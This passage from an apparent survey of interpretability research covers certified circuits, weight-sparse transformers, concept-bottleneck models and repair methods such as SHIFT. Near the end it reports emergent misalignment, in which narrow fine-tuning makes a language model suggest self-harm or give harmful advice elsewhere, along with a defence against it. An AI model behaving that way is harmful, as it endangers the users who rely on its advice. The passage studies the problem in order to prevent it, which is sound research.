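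But calculating the 1.85 figure requires multiplying out the remainders, which a shorter proof has to avoid. One method that takes less computation gave a limit of 10.7, which is too loose to rule out that 41 gets more attention than 42. The method that takes the least computation treated each matrix separately and gave a limit of about 43, which can't rule out that even 36 gets more attention than 42.

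The limit of 43 allows for each matrix amplifying the error from the previous one as much as it can. The errors do not line up this way in the real model, but the researchers could not explain why, so their proof had to cover that case. The model is equally accurate whichever method they use, so the guarantee is weaker only because of what they do not understand about the model.

This problem could grow quickly with depth. If the limit doubled unnecessarily at each of 30 layers, it would be about a billion times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors stay small in a neural network. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, but an estimate would lack the certainty that makes a proof useful against rare failures.

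### Circuits that match a model on nearby images

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the narrower claim that a circuit behaves like the full network on every image close to a few chosen ones. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that takes a single image and produces both outputs. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs, then checks that the two scores for the correct class never differ by more than a set tolerance. To find the circuit, they start with the full network and remove one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still confirm the match.

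They tested this on four small image networks and compared it with an ordinary search that checks only the chosen images. Each circuit had to match its network on and around three images. The table shows average circuit sizes.

| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that match on all nearby images | Certified circuit | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
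| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit matches its network because the search that finds it applies the same check. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is therefore more informative. Those circuits are similar in size to the certified ones and take less than a second to find. These percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

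A circuit certified for a larger range of images can include nearly the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes five times as large on MNIST, the average certified circuit contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it explained little.

They also certified circuits against changes in the values that replace the removed components. They allowed any values that the components could take on a range of images, rather than fixing the values at zero or an average. On CIFAR-10, only 46.4% of circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with averages passed. The certified circuits passed but contained 65.6 of the 72 filters on average.

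Removing components one at a time can also miss a smaller circuit. Suppose three components output x, r and −r, and the network adds them to get x. Removing either r or −r alone changes the answer, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the activations, certifying a circuit against changes in both the images and the replacement values avoids this problem. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed.

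None of these certificates shows that the network is correct. If a small change to an image of a digit makes the network misclassify it, the circuit can make the same error and the two will still match. With the tolerance used for MNIST, the circuit and the network could even predict different digits, because the check only limits the difference between their scores for the correct digit.

### Attempts on larger models

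Later compact proofs cover harder tasks, but still for toy models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains and formally analyses a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), work on this and related tasks produced useful bounds, and more detailed explanations gave better ones. Researchers have had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. The 2026 paper proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that can describe several layers at once, but it leaves the formal proof for one of its examples to future work.

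Other researchers certify less so they can handle more complex networks. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on a transformer's attention when its input changes slightly. They can certify, for example, that the same few tokens keep receiving the most attention. Such a certificate would make a claim about attention more reliable, but it would not show that the model's answer is right.

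*BlockCert* (2025) issues a certificate for each block of a transformer and combines these into one for the whole model. The method is meant to be a middle ground between full formal verification and informal explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats a circuit search on random subsets of the examples and certifies which components would stay in the circuit if the examples changed slightly. This protects against a circuit that depends on a few unusual photos, but it does not bound the network's error rate.

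Compact proofs are far from feasible for present language models. Llama 3 8B has about a million times as many weights as the transformers that find the largest number. Its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so even the cubic proof would involve about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations of three tokens. The argument about averages applies only to models consisting of a single attention layer. Hadad and colleagues report that verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of weights, but that transformers remain a major challenge. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can scale, and think this depends largely on whether researchers can explain large models accurately.

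A proof also needs an exact definition of a correct output. "The largest of these four numbers" is easy to define for every input, but "code with no security vulnerabilities" is much harder to define. Even a complete explanation of a language model's weights would not provide that definition.

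## Models trained or built to be easier to interpret

Many researchers have tried to make models easier to interpret by adding a penalty during training, restricting what a layer can represent, or building named concepts into the architecture. Far fewer have tested whether the resulting models are more robust.

### Penalties on gradients and explanations

The developers of two early methods did both. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained image classifiers with input-gradient regularisation, which minimises the average over the training images of

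L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖².

L is the ordinary loss on an image x with label y, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A small change δ to the input changes the loss by about δ · ∇ₓL, so a change of L2 size ε can raise the loss by at most about ε‖∇ₓL‖. For a change of size 0.1, reducing the gradient's length from 2 to 0.5 lowers this maximum increase from about 0.2 to about 0.05. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported that penalizing this length made classifiers harder to attack and made their gradients easier to interpret as explanations of their outputs.

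The approximation holds only near the original image. The penalty can be small even if the network's loss is flat at every training image but climbs steeply a short distance away. An attack that takes one step along the gradient would then fail, but a multi-step attack such as PGD might still succeed. The penalty can therefore improve the gradients and the network's accuracy under weak attacks more than it improves robustness.

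Boopathy and colleagues (2020) instead penalised changes in the network's explanation maps, which divide a class score among the parts of an image. Their method searches for the small alteration to an image that changes these maps most, then adjusts the weights so that the maps change less. They reported that this also protected the network's predictions, and did so better than adversarial training when the alterations were large, even though the method does not train the network to classify altered images correctly.

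Part of the reason is that when a map's entries add up to the class score, keeping the map stable also keeps the score stable. If an attack lowers the score for "cat" from 5 to 2, for example, the entries must change by at least 3 in total. This holds even if people can't understand the map, so the result links robustness to stable explanations more than to understandable ones.

### Features that respond to one class

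In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether monosemantic features make a classifier more robust. They started with ResNet-18 networks trained on unlabelled photos by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of one photo and different activations to different photos.

They compared the resulting features with those from two methods that make features more monosemantic. Non-negative contrastive learning replaces negative outputs with zero during training, and each feature then responds almost only to photos of one class. The other method trains an SAE on the finished network and uses the SAE's entries as the features.

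The researchers froze all three sets of features and trained a linear classifier on each, with some of the training labels randomly changed. The table shows percentage accuracy on correctly labelled photos. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 54.5 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
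| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 49.9 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 35.7 | 39.1 | 44.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 56.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

A model can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes and the right label is still about 11 times as common as any other. The monosemantic features gave slightly lower accuracy with correct labels and up to 13.7 points higher accuracy with wrong ones. Gaps of about a point may be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, for example, the non-negative features did better with 10% wrong labels (53.9%) than with none (52.8%).

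Monosemantic features also helped on ImageNet-100 when the researchers added random noise to the test photos, and the advantage grew with the noise. They also trained the whole network on labelled photos while keeping its features non-negative. This raised accuracy by 3.9 points with only a tenth of the training photos, and by up to 11.9 points with wrong labels. The non-negative networks fitted their training photos less closely but did better on new ones.

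That pattern is typical of regularisation and suggests a common cause. Both methods make features sparse, and a classifier with fewer active features per photo has fewer ways to memorise wrong labels. Sparsity could produce the gains even if the features had no clear meaning. Comparing these features with equally sparse ones that respond to a mixture of classes would show whether the gains come from sparsity or from clear meaning.

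Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation based on meaning. They measured each feature's semantic consistency, the share of the photos activating it that belong to its most common class. In a classifier trained with 90% wrong labels, the leading features were more consistent for photos it classified correctly than for photos it got wrong. The classifier was most accurate on boathouses, where it relied most on a feature that responded only to boathouses, and least accurate on jeans, where it relied on a feature that responded to several classes. This is a correlation within one classifier, and some classes may be easier both to represent cleanly and to recognise.

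They also built a toy network that compresses 40 concepts into 20 dimensions. A version with superposition kept more than 20 concepts and classified clean data better, while a version without it kept only 20 but did better when inputs were noisy or 90% of the labels were wrong.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing. It covers two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension, and the label depends on which concept has the larger value. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. They score each feature by J, the distance between the two classes' averages divided by the product of the classes' standard deviations. They prove that wrong labels reduce J faster for x₁ − x₂ than for x₁. When at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, x₁ has the higher J.

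However, halving a feature doubles its J, even though a linear classifier could undo the change by doubling a weight. The point at which x₁ overtakes x₁ − x₂ therefore depends on how the features are scaled, which is arbitrary. Apart from ties, the rule "x₁ − x₂ is positive" always gives the right label, which no rule based on x₁ alone can do. With enough data, random errors in fewer than half the labels would not change which rule fits best.

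For language models, the researchers modified LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while its original weights stay fixed. Their version, MonoLoRA, sets negative values in the matrices' calculations to zero. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two datasets and used another model to score how harmful its responses were. The original model scored 4.83 (lower is safer). After training on film reviews, the score was 7.90 with LoRA and 3.53 with MonoLoRA. After training on general instructions, the scores were nearly the same, at 6.12 with LoRA and 6.04 with MonoLoRA. The researchers checked that the new activations were sparse (37% to 46% were zero) but not that they had clearer meanings.

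None of the main experiments used a worst-case attack, and resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to one. If a score depends linearly on the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour photo, a random change typically shifts it about 1/400 as much as the most damaging change of the same L2 size. When the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues had narrowed the abstract's claims to "robustness-related tasks" and to decision boundaries "under noise", and the results support those narrower claims.

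### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Non-negative features make activations sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the connections sparse instead. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

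The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, and counted its edges. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. The ratio was similar at every target loss they tried. In Elimadi's comparison, by contrast, which model had the smaller circuit depended on how much recovery was required.

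Some of these circuits are small enough to follow completely. The one that closes strings has 9 edges. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing lists to predict how the model would fail. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model can treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed this error in the full model. They also made the model treat a flat list as nested by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

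Long lists also fooled dense models of similar capability. Understanding the circuit helped people find this weakness, but the interpretable model still had it. The example supports the claim that interpretability tools can improve safety outcomes, but not that interpretable models are more robust. Gao and colleagues' main experiments did not measure whether sparse or dense models fail more often under attack or distribution shift.

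For a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but also makes the model less capable. Enlarging the model can improve both, which OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability, and in their paper Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

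Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type.

### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

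In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori reproduced the main results on models trained on simple stories, but gave four lines of evidence that the pruning method finds circuits unfaithful to the model's computation.

The method's design makes this plausible, because it chooses components to reduce task loss and circuit size together, and researchers judge the circuit by the same two measures. The search might find components that happen to solve the task alone but do something different in the full model. Gao and colleagues partly address this by showing that removing the circuit's components from the full model severely harms performance. They also acknowledge that replacing activations with their averages is an imperfect test.

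In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. One such rule might be "the token before this one is a quotation mark".

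They then tested whether the rule accounted for the weight's effect. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.002 above its original value, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves the loss 0.009 above its original value, that recovers 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and the rule applies to no more than half the text.

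| Model | Interpretable on the text used to write the rule | Reliably interpretable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of a sample of nonzero weights. Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times the share of interpretable weights, so the advantage of sparsity does not depend on Gao and colleagues' pruning method. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models lack a reliable one-line description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call the results in the last column "robust", meaning that the rule works on new text, not that the model resists attacks.

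### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs, which develops interpretable language models, trained a much larger model, Steerling-8B, around concepts that people had named in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which extends an older design for classifiers called the concept bottleneck. A bottleneck classifier first scores concepts such as "whiskers" and "pointed ears", then uses only those scores to choose between "cat" and "dog".

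Steerling-8B is a language model with a concept module between its transformer and its output. The module expresses each token's score as an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. If the score for "meow" is 6.0, for example, named concepts such as "pets" might contribute 4.0, unnamed ones 1.2 and the remainder 0.8. The developers extracted more than 33,000 named concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model includes unnamed concepts because no list can cover everything a language model needs. Users can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

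As with integrated gradients, an exact sum does not guarantee understanding, because an ordinary transformer still calculates how strongly "pets" is active, and the sum does not show how it does so.

Madsen and colleagues trained families of models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of compute. The module made models slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This second comparison is less controlled because those models also differ in data and training methods.

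The developers used four measures of interpretability, and all of them improved with compute:

- how accurately the model predicts the annotator's concepts
- how cleanly it separates named from unnamed information
- how much of its output passes through concepts instead of the remainder
- how closely its internal version of each concept matches the human label.

The company that built the model also built the annotator, chose these measures and took the measurements. At least one of the trends is unsurprising, since matching the annotator's labels is a prediction task and larger models usually get better at prediction. People might find a larger model no easier to understand. The headline results cover capability, interpretability and steering, but include no test under attack or distribution shift. Such a test would be useful because the developers already have matched models with and without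 the concept module.

### How a model can bypass its concepts

A channel for unnamed information can let a model bypass its named concepts. Debot and Marra (2025) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They call the extra channel a side channel.

They show that a classifier can have perfect concept completeness and still decide entirely through its side channel. The completeness measure they criticise compares the information about the answer in the concepts alone with the information in the concepts and the image together. It is 1 if the image adds nothing. This measure differs from the one Yeh and colleagues use, which is based on accuracy.

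Suppose "whiskers" and "pointed ears" are enough to tell cats from dogs. A classifier scores both concepts, and a separate neural network calculates a number, z, from the photo. The final layer gives both concepts a weight of 0 and z a weight of 1. Completeness is 1, because anyone who knew the concepts could work out z and therefore the answer. Yet the classifier doesn't use the concepts to produce its answer, and inspecting the final layer shows only that the answer depends on z.

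Debot and Marra propose measuring how much the classifier uses the side channel, instead of how much information the side channel contains. They replace the side channel's value with one that does not depend on the photo. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of photos for which the classifier's answer stays the same. In the example, z would be constant, so the classifier would give every photo the same answer. If half the photos showed cats, that answer would match the original one about half the time, and SIS would be about 50%.

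SIS is easy to interpret, but class balance affects its value and sample size affects its precision. If 90% of the photos showed cats and the constant answer was "cat", the same classifier would have an SIS of about 90%. For a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 images, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but their own formula gives about 56% to 64%.

The classifiers in several published designs relied heavily on their side channels when trained for accuracy alone. Some did so even when the concepts contained all the information they needed, as in a task where the model adds two handwritten digits and the concepts are the digits themselves.

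They then added a penalty for disagreement between the answers with and without the side channel. One classifier with a linear final layer judged whether a celebrity in a photo was young. In that classifier, the penalty moved most of the weight from the side channel to concepts such as "gray hair", and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

The loss of accuracy was much larger for linear classifiers on the digit task. These classifiers were accurate only when they depended on the side channel, because a weighted sum of concepts such as "the first digit is 3" cannot represent every combination of digits. A design that used logical rules taken from a decision tree achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence together. Whether interpretability reduces accuracy can therefore depend on the form of the final step, even with the same concepts.

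### What each design changed and what it cost

| Design | Change | Interpretability measure | Robustness test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient regularisation | Penalty on the loss gradient | Readability of the gradients | Attacks | Extra computation, and accuracy if λ is too high |
| Boopathy and colleagues' training | Penalty on changes in explanation maps | Stability of the maps | Attacks | A search for the worst alteration at each training step |
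| Zhang and colleagues' features | Non-negative features or an SAE | Semantic consistency | Wrong labels, noise and natural shifts | 0.1 to 1.7 points of accuracy with correct labels |
| Gao and colleagues' transformers | Nearly all weights set to zero | Circuits about 16 times smaller | No comparison in the main experiments | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B | Named concepts before the output | Four measures chosen by the developer | None in the headline results | A small penalty in loss that does not grow with scale |
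| Debot and Marra's classifiers | Penalty on use of the side channel | SIS | None | From 0.2 points of accuracy to a large loss, depending on the task |

Researchers tested only the two oldest designs against worst-case attacks. Both designs make the network respond more smoothly to small pixel changes, which should improve robustness whether or not it makes the network easier to understand. The language-model designs make much more of the computation readable, but their developers' main comparisons with ordinary models leave out robustness. The experiments do not yet show that making a model's internals easier to understand makes the model more robust.

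### Choosing between designs by a score

Developers might still use an interpretability score to choose between designs if the score predicted which models would fail. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue that existing definitions of interpretability give designers too little guidance. They propose calling a model interpretable to a user if the model and the user reach the same result from every input. Since nobody can check every input, any practical score is a proxy, and developers need to test whether it tracks what they care about.

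Suppose a team wants to know whether circuit size can guide the design of the cat-and-dog classifier. It trains 20 candidates with the same compute and keeps only those that reach about 98% accuracy on ordinary photos. Without the accuracy requirement, a candidate might have a small circuit just because it learned less, as may have happened in Elimadi's second task.

For each candidate, the team then finds the smallest circuit that reaches a set recovery level, such as 95%, using the same search method and ablation each time. It should choose the level in advance, because a different level could reverse the ranking. It should also repeat the measurement with different random seeds. If one candidate's results vary as much between runs as the candidates differ from each other, the score cannot rank them.

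Next, the team tests the candidates on photos not used to design them, including night-camera photos and photos under a multi-step attack. It then checks whether candidates with smaller circuits make fewer errors. With 20 candidates, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 could easily be chance. The team should analyse the night and attack results separately, since a score might predict errors on night photos but not under attack.

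Circuit size also has to improve on predictions from simpler measurements, such as accuracy on slightly blurred photos or the total size of the weights. If accuracy on blurred photos predicts the night-camera errors just as well, the team can choose a design without examining the inside of any classifier. If circuit size helps, the team should confirm the result on new candidates, because a relationship found among 20 classifiers may not hold for others.

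It can be hard to hold both capability and compute fixed. Gao and colleagues compared weight-sparse and dense transformers with matched losses, but the sparse ones needed at least 100 times as much compute. A developer with that much compute could instead train an equally capable dense model and use the rest for adversarial training. The sparse model would have to be more robust than this adversarially trained model, not just an ordinary dense one. Guide Labs' comparison is fairer in this respect because its models with and without concepts use the same compute.

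### When training improves only the score

Choosing the best of 20 candidates by a score optimizes that score only weakly. Training directly on the score is much stronger optimization, because every update changes the weights to raise it, even in ways that do not make the model any easier to understand.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and four equally active features, so F/N, the measure of superposition from *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, is 2.00. If the network multiplied one feature's activation by 97 and divided the weights that read it by 97, its outputs would stay the same. But that feature would now account for 97% of the total activation, and F/N would fall to 0.59. Training that penalised F/N could therefore appear to remove superposition by rescaling features in this way.

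A poorly designed interpretability score can also reward a design even when no model is trained on the score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this by leaving zero weights out of theirs. If they had counted zeros as interpretable, a model with 99% zero weights would have scored at least 99%, however confusing its other weights were.

One safeguard is to train on one measure and judge the result by others. Debot and Marra partly did this. Correcting a classifier's mistaken concepts improved its answers more after training on SIS than before, which suggests that the classifier was using its concepts. People's ability to predict the model's answers would be a stronger check, since it is much harder to optimise by accident. But if developers repeatedly revised a model until it passed, even that test would gradually become less informative.

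### Constraints built into the architecture

Another response is to build the property into the model, so that training cannot produce only the appearance of it. For example, a weight fixed at zero cannot carry information, and information cannot bypass the concepts in a bottleneck that has no side channel. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a penalty only encourages a property locally, while a suitable architecture guarantees it for every input, even outside the training distribution.

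This difference matters most under distribution shift. A penalty might stop the cat-and-dog classifier from using its side channel on daylight photos, but the side channel could still determine its predictions on photos from the night camera. A classifier with no side channel would have to use its concepts on both.

Barbiero and colleagues report interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones. They call the loss of accuracy usually blamed on strict constraints an artefact of model design. Debot and Marra's rule-based classifier supports this for the digit task, where the concepts contain all the necessary information. Their celebrity photos are a harder case because the list of concepts leaves out useful information, which no final step could recover from the concepts alone.

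Concept scores can carry hidden information even in a strict bottleneck. A classifier might learn to give "whiskers" a score of 0.81 for one breed and 0.83 for another, and use the difference to choose its answer. Debot and Marra prevented this by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 and by not letting errors on the final task change how the classifier detects concepts.

A bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends on the concepts, but not that the classifier detects them reliably. An ordinary neural network still has to find whiskers in the pixels, and an attacker can target that step. If a small change to a photo of a cat makes the network miss the whiskers, the classifier may answer "dog" and give "no whiskers" as its reason, which would be an accurate explanation of how it reached the wrong answer.

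## Using knowledge of internals to predict and repair failures

An accurate explanation of a wrong answer is useful if it helps developers predict similar errors or fix their cause. To show that it does, researchers have to test the explanation on data unlike the data they used to find it.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The string "(())" passes both rules and "())" fails both, but ")(" passes only the counting rule. The training data contained no strings that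 pass only the counting rule.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but they differed widely on 1,000 new strings that passed only the counting rule. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule predicts, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule roughly predicts. Another 18 accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although this shortcut would have failed on ordinary strings. The researchers suspect that these models learned the shortcut early in training and later suppressed it, but only on ordinary strings.

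To predict a model's rule without using the new strings, they examined how its attention heads behaved on ordinary ones. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, such as the third position in "())", from all the others by giving them consistently more attention or consistently less. They counted a head as separating the positions if it did this on at least 80% of the strings containing both kinds.

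Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head went on to reject most of the new strings. But 32% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, so lacking one was a much weaker sign of how a model would perform. No model with one layer had a qualifying head, and none learned the nesting rule.

The forecast was less impressive on a second task, in which 79 models turned English statements into questions. A model should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that simply moves the first auxiliary verb starts the question with "Doesn't". Using a head that attends to the main auxiliary to predict which models followed the grammatical rule gave 76% precision and identified 85% of those that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting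 it for every model would have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the forecast based on the head.

Li and colleagues also compared the bracket forecast with simpler ones. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the forecast | Models with familiar training settings | Models with new training settings |
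|---|---|---|
| Presence of a qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers already knew how models with similar settings behaved, the settings alone gave the best forecast. Information from the models' internals helped only with a new combination of depth and weight decay. Even then, general statistics such as the largest attention weight did as well as the interpretable head, so understanding the internals added little accuracy.

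Anyone who can name the two rules can also learn which one a bracket model follows more easily, by giving it ")(" and seeing what it outputs. A forecast from internals would be more valuable where nobody can produce the relevant inputs in advance, but Li and colleagues needed the relevant inputs to check their forecast.

### A good predictor can be a bad target for repair

The same experiments show why developers should not move directly from a prediction to a repair. Most of the qualifying heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always favoured positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Sign-matching heads favoured those positions only if the string also ended with too many closing brackets. Both types predicted the nesting rule about equally well.

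The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at applying the nesting rule to the new strings, but models with sign-matching heads improved. A developer who strengthened sign-matching heads because good models tended to have them would probably have made the models worse.

Tests on ordinary strings would not have revealed this, because the intervention lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). In the English models, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference to either. Causal evidence can still improve forecasts. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal effect predicted errors on unfamiliar data better than features without one.

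*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using predictions to decide which fix to try. In its example, two explanations of how a translation model handles gender are equally reproducible. One is that the model uses professions as a proxy for gender, and the other is that it uses gender directly. They predict different behaviour on unfamiliar data, so testing those predictions would show which explanation justifies an intervention.

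### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a repair method called SHIFT on a faulty classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies, using activations from the small language model Pythia-70M. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier identified the right profession only 61.9% of the time, while its predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

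To find out what the classifier used, the researchers broke Pythia's activations into SAE features. They estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each feature to zero, and selected the 67 features with large effects. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.

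Next, they set those 55 features to zero. This can also remove useful information, so SHIFT has an optional last step that trains the repaired classifier further on the original, biased biographies. The table shows results on the balanced set, in per cent. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

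| Method | Right profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

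Training on balanced biographies fixed the problem about as well as the full SHIFT procedure, with almost the same accuracy and a slightly better result for the worst group. SHIFT is therefore most useful when developers cannot get labelled examples that separate the misleading cue from the right answer.

In that situation, interpretation seems to have helped. Features people chose by reading them worked as well overall as features chosen automatically with balanced labels, and better for the worst-performing group. The researchers abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

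The main comparison does not include one simple alternative. A developer who suspected that gender was the problem could delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training. This might remove much of the cue without access to the model's internals.

The result also comes from one very small model and one pair of professions. The SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and nobody can judge whether a cue in the unexplained part is relevant.

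### Blocking concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features after the classifier has learned to use them. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted concepts while the model is still learning. If a concept has direction v, with length 1, the method replaces the activations h with

h − (h · v)v.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Later layers can no longer extract the concept from these activations, so training cannot make them rely on it. If the concept is "grass", the cat-and-dog classifier has to learn from something else, such as ears, even though every dog in its training photos is on a lawn.

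The method needs no new training examples, but someone has to choose the concepts. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), which uses a similar technique, shows that this choice matters. The researchers blocked SAE features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the gain did not come simply from having fewer features. However, removing relevant information should do harm, so blocking the same number of random features would have been a fairer comparison.

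Researchers have also used this approach against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to let models learn the narrow behaviour without also behaving badly elsewhere.

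The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice and compared it with the original model on 44 prompts. They selected the SAE features whose average activation had changed most, then tested whether steering with each one could make the original model misbehave and the fine-tuned model behave better. The steering test excluded features that had changed alongside the behaviour without causing it.

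During a new round of fine-tuning, they penalised the model whenever a selected feature moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Suppose a harmful feature has a strength of 0.5 in the original model. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.8, the penalty is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the method blocks the feature. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.3, the penalty is zero.

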